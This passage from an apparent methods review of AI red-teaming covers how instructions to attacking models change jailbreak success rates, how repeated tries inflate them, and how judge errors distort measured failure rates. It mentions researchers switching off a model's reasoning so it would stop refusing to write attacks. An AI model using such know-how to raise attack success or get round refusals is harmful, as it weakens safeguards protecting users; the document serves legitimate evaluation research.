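For the experiment, Feffer and colleagues chose five briefs meant for people. A prompt for an attacking model depends on the surrounding software, which makes it hard to change one feature at a time.

| Source of the brief | Original task | Words | Examples | Definitions of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Make a chat assistant behave badly | 169 | Yes | No |
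| Meta | Get a chatbot to use offensive language | 138 | No | Yes |
| KAIST, a Korean university | Find stereotyped replies about regional universities | 73 | No | No |
| Gray Swan, an AI security company | Look for weaknesses in computer systems | 159 | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Make AI agents misbehave, in a competition | 373 | Yes | Yes |

The 45 versions cover three kinds of harm (autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of precision. For psychological harm, the broad version named the category itself, the narrower one named self-harm, and the most specific added one particular request. GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open-weight model, rewrote the briefs, wrote the attacks and refined them with a published automated method. The five target models were also open-weight. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. Of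 the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results, and the rest were lost because of faulty model responses.

| Success rate (%) | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad risk | 19.2 | 14.6 | 20.7 | 18.3 |
| Narrower risk | 18.9 | 13.1 | 16.0 | 16.1 |
| Specific request | 15.3 | 12.5 | 22.7 | 17.3 |
| Short brief | 16.9 | 10.9 | 24.3 | 18.0 |
| Medium brief | 15.9 | 13.3 | 15.1 | 14.9 |
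| Long brief | 19.9 | 15.7 | 23.2 | 19.2 |
| With examples | 25.3 | 18.4 | 20.7 | 21.7 |
| Without examples | 12.9 | 10.4 | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| With definitions | 15.8 | 13.8 | 15.5 | 15.1 |
| Without definitions | 19.2 | 13.3 | 22.6 | 18.7 |

To separate these influences, the researchers fitted a mixed model, a regression in which some terms describe the properties of interest and others absorb differences between groups. It predicts the log-odds of success, where p is the probability that an attack succeeds:

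log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + precision + length + examples + definitions + kind of harm + original brief + target model

The last three terms account for differences in the general level of success between kinds of harm, original briefs and targets. All four properties of the instructions were statistically significant. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much worse the model fits without a property, was 150.9 for length, 26.4 for precision, 11.3 for examples and only 4.1 for definitions (p = 0.042).

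### What the researchers assigned, and what came with the brief

The effect of the named risk is the study's firmest result, because Feffer and colleagues rewrote every brief for all nine risks, so differences between the original briefs can't explain the differences between risks. For psychological harm, narrowing the risk from self-harm in general to one specific request raised the success rate from 16.0% to 22.7%. Narrowing the risk lowered the success rate for the other two kinds of harm.

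It is less clear that precision itself caused these changes. Each level has only three descriptions, and the narrower form of autonomy harm was copyright infringement, which is almost a different subject. The mixed model also has no term for the individual rewritten brief, so it treats the roughly 460 results from one brief as more independent than they are. This is the same mistake as ignoring that one tester made 20 attempts, and it probably makes the p-values too small.

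The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker still, because the researchers only noted which of the five original briefs had these features, rather than adding them at random. The comparisons of 21.7% with 14.4% and of 15.1% with 18.7% are therefore each between two briefs and the other three. The UK institute's brief has both features and counts towards both 21.7% and 15.1%, so the gap between those two figures must come from the other brief in each pair, which is Anthropic's for 21.7% and Meta's for 15.1%. If every brief contributed about equally, Anthropic's did about 13 points better than Meta's.

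Meta's brief has definitions where Anthropic's has examples, but it also limits messages to 30 words and asks testers to avoid clearly offensive wording. Either rule could weaken an attack if the rewritten versions kept it. Gray Swan's brief has neither examples nor definitions, but it is also about breaking into computer systems, so it is an awkward starting point for psychological harm. Five briefs are too few to separate these explanations, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the briefs may explain part of the effects. The effect of length is also hard to separate from other differences, because the researchers measured length after the rewriting rather than assigning it.

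The labels for whether a brief defines the risk are also unreliable. The researchers included a definition in the prompt whenever they asked GLM-4.7-Flash to rewrite a brief, and the model sometimes copied it into the rewrite. One published rewrite of Anthropic's brief is labeled as having no definition, yet it uses the words "defined as" to explain what copyright harm means. Some attacks in the group without definitions therefore came from a brief that had one.

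A repeat with a stronger attacker weakens the result further. When a proprietary frontier model wrote the briefs and the attacks, neither examples (p = 0.083) nor definitions (p = 0.182) had a significant effect in the original mixed model. Both became highly significant once the researchers removed the term for the original brief. They argue that this term overlaps too much with the two features. It does overlap with them, but that overlap makes it hard to separate the features' effects from other differences between the briefs. Removing the term assumes that the five briefs differ in no important way beyond the four measured properties. In this repeat, the leftover variance between briefs was ten times as large as before.

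### The size of the effect beside the choice of model

Feffer and colleagues also conclude that the kind of harm testers are instructed to look for matters nearly as much as which model they test. In their mixed-effects model, a typical change (one standard deviation) in the model under test multiplies the odds of success by 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm multiplies them by 1.24. Those changes would raise a success rate of 15% to about 19% and 18%, respectively.

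That conclusion depends on the five open-weight targets, whose success rates were fairly similar. When the researchers added a proprietary frontier model as a sixth target, the variance between targets rose from 0.074 to 3.035. A typical change of target then multiplied the odds by about 5.7, enough to raise a success rate from 15% to 50%. The instructions still had effects in the same directions, but these were small compared with the differences between models. However, a developer's new model and its previous release may have much closer success rates, and in that comparison changing the instructions could easily hide a real improvement or look like one.

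### One judge and no human testers

All these rates come from a single judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same 520 replies from a Llama model to eight evaluators used in published red-teaming research, and the measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The evaluator with the lowest rate missed 16 of the 26 replies that a human annotator had marked as successes, and 14 of those 16 concerned misinformation.

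A blind spot like this is especially troublesome in a study of instructions. If one set of instructions leads attackers towards misinformation and another towards violence, a judge that overlooks misinformation will make the first set look less effective even if both work equally well.

The lack of human testers matters especially for the result on definitions. Feffer and colleagues suggest that formal definitions lowered the success rate by drawing a boundary that may trigger a refusal. A human contractor who has agreed to do the job is unlikely to refuse just because the brief defines the harm, and may well find the definition useful. GLM-4.7-Flash, by contrast, refused to write attacks until the researchers switched off its reasoning.

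### When two success rates are comparable

Even with a perfect judge, two attack success rates may measure different quantities. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) draw an analogy to medicine, where nobody would compare two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part. They argue that a success rate's estimand, the quantity it is meant to estimate, depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue and how often, and the conditions they work under, such as the number of tries. Two rates are comparable when their estimands match and each rate measures its estimand validly. Valid measurement requires, among other things, a judge that makes similar errors on both models.

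A weakness of the experiment on instructions is that the brief influences which goals an attacker chooses, so a higher success rate may mean better attacks or merely easier requests. Feffer and colleagues print one attack that asks for an original game concept in the style of a well-known title without directly copying it, which would hardly harm anyone. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a published set of "harmful" prompts. They judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten prompts about political activities.

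The number of tries can distort a comparison even more. An earlier study had reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a rival. Chouldechova and colleagues worked out that the new method had 392 tries at each goal (eight at each of 49 settings), from which a scoring model picked the most promising reply, while the rival had one. Suppose every try has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that all 392 fail is 0.99^392, or about 2%, so the chance of at least one success is

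1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98.

A method that works once in a hundred tries can therefore have a reported success rate of 98%.

Two models with the same single-try success rate can have very different rates after many tries, so matching the single-try rates doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one model always complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 80. Then 20% of requests succeed whether each is tried once or 49 times. A second model complies with each of the 100 requests 20% of the time. Its single-try rate is also 20%, but with 49 tries almost every request succeeds at least once.

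Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in two Llama 2 models. As they made the sampling more random, the success rate on a single try stayed near 20% except at the most extreme settings, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose. They also sent 160 unaltered prompts to the smaller model 50 times each and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier comparison that used a different judge, the best specialised attack reached 88% on that model with about as many tries, and many of the other attacks scored below 60%. Much of the measured success of such attacks may just come from making many tries.

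Human testers also retry failed requests. A tester who sends ten versions of one request and succeeds once has a success rate of 100% per goal and 10% per message, so both groups in an embedded experiment have to record attempts in the same way.

A team that wants to find examples can still make ten thousand tries, as long as nobody turns the result into a rate and compares it with another team's. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof", meaning that it shows a failure is possible or turns up one that nobody had thought of.

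A high success rate can also be uninformative about safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that a procedure provides evidence only to the extent that it succeeds more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. Suppose a red-teaming campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a new model, that failure is nine times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If the campaign instead breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, the same failure is only 1.5 times as probable for a safe model. A brief that raises the success rate against every model could therefore help testers find failures while making the exercise a worse test of safety.

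### What studies of human testers add

Studies with human testers give good reasons to assign testers at random and hold their effort constant, but they don't yet show which instructions work best. Anthropic's brief comes from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which describes an exercise with 324 crowdworkers. A minority of the workers produced the overwhelming majority of the data, and some were much more effective than others.

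Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, came closest to an experiment on the instructions given to human red-teamers. They had 225 red-teamers hold 8,360 conversations with a model and randomly varied the instructions, including which rule to make the model break, how hard to push, and sometimes which demographic group to target. They assigned half of the attacks on each group to its own members and half to outsiders, to compare the two. The conversations followed the instructions closely, and their most common themes were gender, race and medicine.

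Weidinger and colleagues also conclude, from a visual map of the conversations, that their method produced less clustering than two earlier exercises, but their counts don't clearly support this. The three largest of 20 topic clusters hold 56% of the STAR conversations, compared with 52% and 43% for the earlier exercises. The random draw also has a limitation. It mostly changed what testers looked for, so it can't show whether a definition or an example helps someone looking for a given harm.

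The effect of expertise is hard to study by comparing past exercises. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* found that teams of subject experts also tended to have fewer limits on time and computing, so their results reflect resources as well as skill. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) studied team format in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, comparing the success and cost of groups with different numbers of question writers. But they wrote the questions themselves and didn't run a full experiment, so their results are weak evidence about how to organise a team of contractors.

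*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) shows that randomizing testers is practical on a large scale. Crowdworkers were randomly assigned to write questions that would fool one of two models, or to write ordinary questions with no model to fool. The 741 people who wrote questions used the same set of passages and received the same base pay, and separate workers checked about a fifth of the questions. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on a broad collection of other datasets, so the questions that exposed more errors were not better for the researchers' main purpose.

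That study can't isolate the effect of incentives, because only the workers trying to fool a model could double their pay through bonuses. Red-teamers could adapt the protocol in *A Laboratory Experiment on Using Different Financial-Incentivization Schemes in Software-Engineering Experimentation* (2022), which compares three performance-pay schemes with pay that doesn't depend on performance.

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) observed 11 industry practitioners red-teaming by hand for about ten minutes, then for ten with suggested risk categories, and finally for thirty with a tool that rewrites prompts to suit a persona they had created. Everyone used the methods in this order, so practice and the extra time could explain any advantage of the persona tool. Participants who wrote a persona in the first person were more reluctant to escalate harmful content than those who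 invented a character, and one said that writing "I" "felt too close". A simulated attacker might not have this reaction.

### An embedded experiment on definitions of harm

A live test would be a good way to check whether definitions reduce the failures that people find. Many developers already have a written definition of each harm, and adding it to a brief takes almost no effort. A developer could run the test when red-teaming a new chat model for replies that damage users' mental health, the harm with the widest gap in the simulation (15.5% with definitions and 22.6% without).

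Half of the testers would get the usual brief plus the developer's definition of psychological harm. The other half would get the usual brief plus an equally long passage on how to fill in the recording form. Without that passage, the experiment could not separate the effect of the definition from the effect of length, which was the strongest predictor in the simulation. Neither brief would contain examples.

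The developer would randomize testers, not individual attempts. Each tester would make 20 attempts of at most ten messages each, with the same time limit and hourly pay. Before each attempt, the tester would write down a goal. Pursuing the same goal in a new conversation would count as a new attempt, so neither group could gain from unrecorded retries.

Testers would use the first ten attempts to discover failures, choosing their own goals within the subject. The outcome would be the number of distinct, confirmed failures that each group found. The developer should also report how varied the attacks were, because the most successful attacks may not be the most varied. In a separate automated test by Deng and colleagues, the most successful persona succeeded 25.7% of the time and had a diversity score of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Automatically generated personas of ordinary users succeeded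 16.0% of the time but produced the most varied prompts, with a score of 0.67.

The developer would use the other ten attempts to estimate the success rate, drawing their goals at random from a fixed list that both groups share. Neither brief could then raise the rate by steering testers towards easier goals. The free attempts have to come first, because seeing the list would give testers ideas.

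A higher rate on the assigned goals still wouldn't show which brief measures better. Each tester could therefore make five of these attempts on the new model and five on an older one known to be worse from independent evidence, such as rates in real use. Testers wouldn't know which model was which. Suppose testers given the definition succeed in 10% of attempts on the new model and 25% on the old one, while those without it succeed in 30% and 35%. The brief with the definition would then separate the models better, even though it draws out fewer failures. This part would need far more testers than the discovery part, or several pooled exercises, because it measures an interaction.

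Two reviewers who know neither the tester's brief nor the model would judge every transcript by the same preset criteria. If their ratings differed widely, a third reviewer could read their reasons and add another rating, as in STAR. Testers should also record whether they think each attempt succeeded. Testers without a definition may claim more successes, and reviewers may reject more of those claims. Giving testers the definition could therefore reduce the number of successes they claim, even if the number reviewers confirm stays the same or rises.

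Under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size example, a developer would need about 70 testers per brief to detect a gap as large as the simulated one for psychological harm in the ten free attempts. A developer with 60 testers in total would have to pool the results of two or three exercises.

Testers in this experiment would read distressing material. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes a session with psychological surveys before and after the task, followed by a meditation break, an interview and a debriefing. The developer could use a similar routine and compare the survey results between groups. A brief that helps testers find slightly more failures may not be worth using if it leaves them noticeably worse off.

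If the group with the definition found clearly fewer distinct failures, the developer could give the definition only to reviewers during discovery. Repeating the experiment for physical harm would then test the simulation, because its success rate for physical harm was about the same with definitions (13.8%) as without them (13.3%). If human testers showed a gap for psychological harm but not for physical harm, the simulation would have correctly predicted both results.

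## Testing rubrics and judges

In the experiment on definitions, two people would read every transcript. Most evaluations produce too many transcripts for that, so a language model judges them using a rubric. Both people and models make mistakes, so anyone comparing rubrics needs to know how mistakes on individual outputs affect the reported rate.

### How a judge's errors distort a failure rate

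Let α be the true share of outputs that are failures. A judge flags some share of the real failures, called its true positive rate (TPR), and some share of the acceptable outputs, called its false positive rate (FPR). Real failures make up α of the outputs and acceptable ones make up the other 1 − α, so on average the judge will report

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still treat them unequally. In their example, attacks on both systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs. The expected attack success rate is nevertheless 46% for system A and 60% for system B. These error rates would produce that result:

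| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.80 | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.80 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

The judge flags B's outputs more readily, so it misses fewer of B's failures but raises more false alarms. These two differences cancel out in the accuracy figure but not in the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues also give a real case, in which two different judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm. The researchers who noticed this rarely saw the same mistake with other models.

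When failures are rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the failures it catches. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports harmful responses from 1.5% of conversations with one Qwen model and 3.1% with a smaller one. If these are the true rates, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable outputs would flag about 6.3% and 7.6% of the transcripts. The smaller model would appear to fail only about a fifth more often, when it actually fails about twice as often.

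Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when a judge's reported failure rate is too high or too low. It is too high whenever the true failure rate, α, is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). For the judge in the Qwen example, that threshold is one third, so the reported rate will be too high for any model that fails less than a third of the time.

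### Correcting the rate, and when the correction fails

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

α = (rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For Chouldechova's two systems, (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 both equal 0.5, as they should. Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

To use this correction, evaluators need the judge's error rates, which they estimate by having people label a sample of outputs (a calibration set). Lee and colleagues derive an interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. For example, suppose a judge flags 8% of 10,000 transcripts, and in a calibration set it flags 90 of 100 real failures and five of 100 acceptable outputs. The corrected rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 3.5%. If the evaluators treat the error rates as exact, the 95% interval runs from 2.9%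 to 4.2%. But five in 100 is a rough estimate of the false positive rate, and an interval that allows for this runs from zero to about 8%.

When failures are rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from false alarms, so labelling more acceptable outputs narrows the interval much more than labelling more failures. With 1,000 acceptable outputs in the calibration set and the same error rates, the interval would narrow to about 2% to 5%. Adding 900 real failures instead would hardly change it. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about ten outputs of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

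The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so it becomes unstable when a judge flags good and bad outputs at nearly the same rate. It can also be badly wrong if evaluators measure the error rates on one model and apply them to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example with exam questions, where the judge marks answers as correct rather than harmful but the arithmetic is the same. On biology questions, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with shared error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind. The interval ran from 19 to 49 points, well away from zero, so the wrong result looked conclusive.

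The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with a TPR − FPR of 0.09 compared with 0.38. When Fiedler used separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, which reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to show which model did better.

A different method, called PPI++, coped better. It starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by how much the judge's rate on all the outputs differs from its rate on that sample:

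estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in sample).

The method sets the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is nearly useless, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone. In the biology case, the method correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was still too large, and the interval excluded the true difference. Fiedler advises making a weaker claim when a judge is this poor, whichever correction is used. To compare two models in an alignment evaluation, people therefore have to label outputs from both.

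### Twelve wordings of one rubric

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how much the judge's instructions alone can change a failure rate. Six models each answered 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored the same answers under 12 prompts. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that would enable the harmful behaviour. In half the prompts, Zhang asked the judge to check a response claim by claim, and in the other half to give one overall verdict. Half the prompts in each group also described the judge as an experienced safety expert. Zhang wrote three versions, meant to be equivalent, of each of the four combinations.

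| Model tested | Swing across all 12 prompts (points) | Largest swing from rewording alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Average | 13.4 | 10.8 |

DeepSeek V3's failure rate was 13.3% under one prompt and 37.5% under another. Deliberate differences in method affected the results much less than wording did. Asking for an overall verdict instead of a claim-by-claim check raised the average rate from 10.7% to 13.6%. But two claim-by-claim prompts, neither with an expert persona, gave DeepSeek rates of 17.8% and 35.1%. The first prompt's system prompt asked the judge to "perform claim-level analysis", while the second's told it to "decompose and evaluate" responses at the claim level.

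Most of the swing came from the 100 copyright items, where the rate moved by 39.6 points between prompts. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points. The shared definition of harm may be partly responsible. Its term "actionable information" suits a request for help with a chemical weapon but is hard to apply to a request for a passage from a novel, so the rubric doesn't make clear how the judge should score one. If that is the cause, a separate definition for copyright might remove much of the instability, though Zhang didn't test one.

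The models' ranking changed less across prompts than their rates did. DeepSeek V3 ranked clearly as the least safe under every prompt, but models in the middle, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often changed places. If a developer's new model is only slightly safer than its last one, the choice of prompt could likewise change which of the two ranks as safer.

Zhang makes clear that this is a sensitivity study. No person labelled the answers, so nobody knows whether 13.3% or 37.5% is closer to the true figure for DeepSeek V3.

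### Accurate judges that make different mistakes

Vaugrante and Hagendorff did compare judges with a reference standard, and their results look much more reassuring. They tested ten judge models on two tasks, varying the judge's prompt and rating scale.

In the first task, judges rated how positive or how toxic a sentence was, and the researchers compared these ratings with the average rating from 10 or 15 people. Across 240 combinations of settings, a judge's mean rating differed from people's by an average of only 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. Ratings of individual sentences were off by about 0.49 points on average. The means were closer because ratings that were too high partly cancelled ratings that were too low. But changing the scale alone moved one judge's average toxicity rating by 0.93 points. Judges rated toxicity too high when the scale ran from −3 to 3, probably because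 zero on such a scale looks like "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic".

In the second task, judges decided whether answers to 600 difficult exam questions were correct, and their average accuracy was 96.5%. That figure is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. The judges were given the correct answers, which a judge of harmful behaviour never has. And for 553 of the 600 answers, the judges' own verdict served as the ground truth because at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed on it, so any mistake that nearly all the judges shared counted as correct. On the other 47 answers, which people settled by hand, accuracy was 64.4%.

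Judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Leniency was 81.3% with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one.

That 28.9-point fall is in a share of a small number of errors, so it had much less effect on the pass rate. The minimal prompt led to 406 errors in 12,000 verdicts, with about 330 wrong answers accepted and 76 right answers rejected, which raised the pass rate by 2.1 points. The long prompt led to 475 errors, but these split almost evenly and raised the pass rate by only 0.2 points. The change of prompt therefore moved the pass rate by about 1.9 points. Changing the judge model had a larger effect. By the same calculation, the pass rate was 5.6 points too high with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge and 0.8 points too low with GPT-5.6 Terra. Gemini's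 overestimate may partly reflect a bias towards its own model family, since another Gemini model had written the answers.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zhang found swings of up to 24 points, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a shift of about 2. The results are compatible because the items differed in how hard they were to judge. Few exam answers are open to dispute when the judge has the answer key, but whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful depends on the judge's threshold for harm, which a small change in wording can shift.

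Both studies contain evidence for this explanation. In Zhang's experiment, GPT-4.1's rate changed by only 2.1 points, and the rate for harassment didn't change. In the exam task, switching to another judge model changed 4.1% of all verdicts but 36.5% of those on the 47 ambiguous answers. Changing the level of detail in the prompt changed 2.5% of all verdicts and 17.5% of those on the ambiguous answers.

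The statistics also differ. Zhang reports the gap between the highest and lowest of 12 results, which tends to grow with each added prompt, while the 1.9-point shift is the difference between two averages over ten models and two levels of reasoning. But a gap of 24 points is far too large for the choice of statistic alone to explain.

Alignment evaluations probably contain more ambiguous items than exams do. A model may comply halfway, add a warning to a dangerous answer, or do something its user never asked for but might not mind. A developer therefore shouldn't take the 96.5% figure as a guide to how well its own judge works. It can check a sample of the judge's decisions instead, and it will learn most from the outputs on which two reasonable rubrics disagree.

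### Running the same judge twice

Some disagreement between two rubrics is unrelated to the rubrics, because a language model may change its verdict when rerun on the same input. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) measured this variation on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge decides which of two models better answered a prompt. She had GPT-4.1 judge the same 500 prompts and pairs of answers under eight sets of instructions, and she ran each set at least twice without changing anything.

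The usual instructions gave overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100 in three runs. On average, 21.2% of prompts changed outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) between two runs. The runs used temperature zero, which is meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. The overall score stayed steady because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

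To measure the effect of new instructions, Yorke takes the percentage of outcomes that differ between the old and new instructions, then subtracts the average percentage that differ between repeated runs of the same instructions. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes, but this was only 6.7 points above the rate for repeated runs, and the overall score barely changed. Asking for a verdict without any reasoning changed 41.6% of outcomes, 28.2 points above the rate for repeated runs, and lowered the score by 4.1 points.

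The judge that gave no reasons was also much more consistent, changing only 5.6% of its verdicts when run again. This was partly because it called more ties, which rose from 18.5% of prompts to 43.5%. Nobody labelled the answers (apart from four that Yorke could check), so the study can't show whether those ties were right. An evaluator who chose a judge for consistency alone would have picked this one without knowing whether its verdicts were right.

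Yorke deliberately chose two models with close scores, which makes changes of outcome more likely than in most comparisons. Judging whether one output is harmful is also a different task from choosing between two answers. The 21.2% therefore can't be used to estimate how often a safety judge would contradict itself, but any evaluator can easily do the same kind of rerun. Neither Zhang nor Vaugrante and Hagendorff included one. Zhang's largest swings are far greater than the one-point drift in Yorke's scores, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

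### A worked comparison of two rubrics

Suppose a developer has two candidate rubrics for scoring 2,000 transcripts from one model. Rubric A counts an output as a failure only if the model fully carries out a harmful request. Rubric B also counts partial compliance that would give real help. The developer named A the official rubric in advance.

A language-model judge scores every transcript under rubric A and rubric B, in separate sessions. It flags 300 transcripts (15%) under A and 420 (21%) under B, and the two rubrics disagree on 8% of transcripts. The developer then runs both again. If 1% of verdicts change under A and 3% under B, chance accounts for about 2 of those 8 percentage points.

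Experts can't read all 2,000 transcripts, so the developer draws a random sample from each of the four combinations of the two rubrics' verdicts. It samples most heavily from the transcripts on which the rubrics disagree. Like blinded assessors in a clinical trial, the experts don't know which rubric flagged a transcript.

| Verdicts | Transcripts | Read by experts | Real failures among those read | Estimated real failures in the group |
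|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rubrics flag it | 280 | 70 | 63 | 252 |
| Only A flags it | 20 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Only B flags it | 140 | 70 | 42 | 84 |
| Neither flags it | 1,560 | 120 | 1 | 13 |
| Total | 2,000 | 280 | 118 | 361 |

The last column scales each sample up to its group. For example, 63 of 70 is 90%, and 90% of 280 is 252. The estimated true rate is 361 / 2,000, or about 18%. The experts read far more of the flagged transcripts than of the others, so the raw share of failures among the transcripts they read, 118 of 280 or 42%, isn't an estimate of the failure rate. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives the same warning about its own audit of 240 responses, which deliberately included extra cases where automatic judges disagreed.

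B's advantage in catching failures is well supported. The judge catches an estimated 336 real failures with B and 264 with A. It catches 252 with both, so the difference of 72 comes from the 84 it catches only with B and the 12 it catches only with A. The experts read every transcript that only A flagged and half of those that only B flagged, so the interval around 72 is fairly narrow, from about 61 to 83. For new transcripts from the same model, it widens to between 50 and 94. B also raises more false alarms, 84 against 36. A team that wants to find and fix failures would probably accept 48 more false alarms to catch 72 more failures.

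Which rubric gives the more accurate rate is much less clear. The estimated true rate of 18% is almost exactly halfway between A's 15% and B's 21%. But the experts found only one failure among the 120 transcripts that neither rubric flagged, and it accounts for 13 of the estimated 361 failures. If they had found none there, the estimate would be 17.4%, which is closer to A's rate, and if they had found two, it would be 18.7%, which is closer to B's.

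One failure in 120 is consistent with a true share from nearly zero to about 4.6%, so the 1,560 unflagged transcripts could contain anywhere from one failure to about 70. This uncertainty alone means the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 17.5% to 21%. B's TPR could be from 80% to 96%, and A's from 63% to 76%. Across these ranges, B still catches 1.27 times as many failures as A, because the failures that both rubrics miss don't affect that ratio.

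The developer could reduce the uncertainty by having experts read more of the 1,560 unflagged transcripts. If they read 600 and found five failures, the 1,560 would probably contain between five and 30, and the true rate would lie between about 17.7% and 18.9%. Picking out the suspicious transcripts first would take less reading. The judge could score all 1,560 again with a deliberately oversensitive rubric, and the experts could read everything it flags plus a random sample of the rest. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) similarly recommends fewer human reviews where the model's verdicts predict people's well, and finds that this reduces the number of reviews most when the model is reliable on some kinds of output and poor on others.

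### Why experts should read what nobody flagged

Having experts read only the flagged transcripts would save 120 readings, and the developer could still compare how many failures each rubric catches. But the developer couldn't estimate how many failures both rubrics miss, and so couldn't estimate the true failure rate. Medical researchers call this verification bias. For example, doctors usually recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test for prostate cancer is above some threshold, so nobody knows how many men below it have the disease. Statistical corrections need at least some verified negatives, and *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* found these corrections inadequate when there are few false negatives. The developer would have the same problem, because only one of the 120 unflagged transcripts contains a missed failure.

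For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues checked safety judges against human labels for 6,642 responses that four open-weight models gave under attack. To save effort, they included only responses that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so the labels can't show how many harmful responses that judge missed. The human labelers agreed that 1,437 of the responses (22%) were harmful.

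Four other judges then scored a balanced selection of these responses. Their accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing, and it varied with the model under attack. When attackers asked directly for something harmful, one judge correctly scored about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. This is strong evidence that a judge's error rate can depend on which model is attacked, but weaker evidence that safety judges in general are no better than guessing, because the selection left out the plain refusals and other easy cases that the first judge hadn't flagged.

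Schwinn and colleagues corrected attack success rates by multiplying them by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after this correction. That attack tries many variations of a prompt, which gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add successful attacks that the judge missed, so the corrected rates may be too low.

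They also found that agreement between judges was a poor sign of accuracy. On several kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Vaugrante and Hagendorff, however, found that averaging three judges built on different models cut the bias in mean sentiment and toxicity ratings by more than a third. Averaging removes mistakes that differ from judge to judge, but not the ones they share. In the worked example, only the experts could show that about 28 of the 280 transcripts flagged under both rubrics were acceptable.

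### When the experts disagree

All these calculations treat the experts' labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that either people don't disagree or someone has already settled their disagreements. How evaluators settle these disagreements can change the true rate as much as the choice of rubric does.

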